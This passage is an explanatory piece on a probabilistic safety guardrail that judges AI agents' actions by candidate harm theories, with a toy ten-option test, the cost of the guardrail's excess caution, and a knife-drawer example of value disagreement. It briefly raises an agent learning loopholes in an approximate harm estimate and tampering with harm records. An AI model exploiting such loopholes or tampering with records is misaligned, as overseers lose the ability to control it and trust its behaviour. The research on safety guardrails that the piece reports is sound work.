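
This result avoids the problem that selection causes for conformal calibration. It does not need exchangeability, and when the bound holds, it holds for every action at once, so a planner can search through any number of plans. But it requires the true theory to be among the candidates and the system to compute the probabilities exactly. The predictors that had all learned the normal speed of a car on a slippery road would fail the first condition. A neural network that only approximates the probabilities fails the second, and the paper lists as an open problem that an agent might learn to find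 loopholes in such an estimate.

The researchers tested the idea on a simple game in which an agent chooses among ten options with unknown rewards, and a reward above a threshold ends the game in an explosion. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 90 percent guarantee requires an α below about 0.0001. With α close to zero, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average. The paper gives no method for limiting the guardrail's excess caution, and notes that some simple theories may keep classifying harmless actions as harmful however much data the system collects.

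Bengio has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI systems that could estimate such risks for other AI systems' actions.

In this approach every theory contains its own account of harm. Developers don't have to write a definition, but they do need a process that produces data about harm, which the paper leaves to future work. One theory may define harm as injury to people, and another as whatever the records list as harm. As long as the records are correct, both theories predict the same data, so the data can't distinguish them. If a record is wrong, the data favours the second theory. This is the same ambiguity as between the two reporters in the work on eliciting latent knowledge. A small enough α keeps both theories in the set, and if the first one also classifies tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

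Disagreement about values is harder to handle than uncertainty about facts. Suppose a robot could lock the knife drawer of an elderly person who sometimes cuts herself. Her family thinks the harm is her injuries, while she thinks it is the loss of her independence. More observations can establish how often she cuts herself, but not which account is right. A guardrail that judges each action by the most cautious theory may reject both locking the drawer and leaving it open. If it excludes one account as implausible, the people who chose the prior probabilities and the labels have decided for her.
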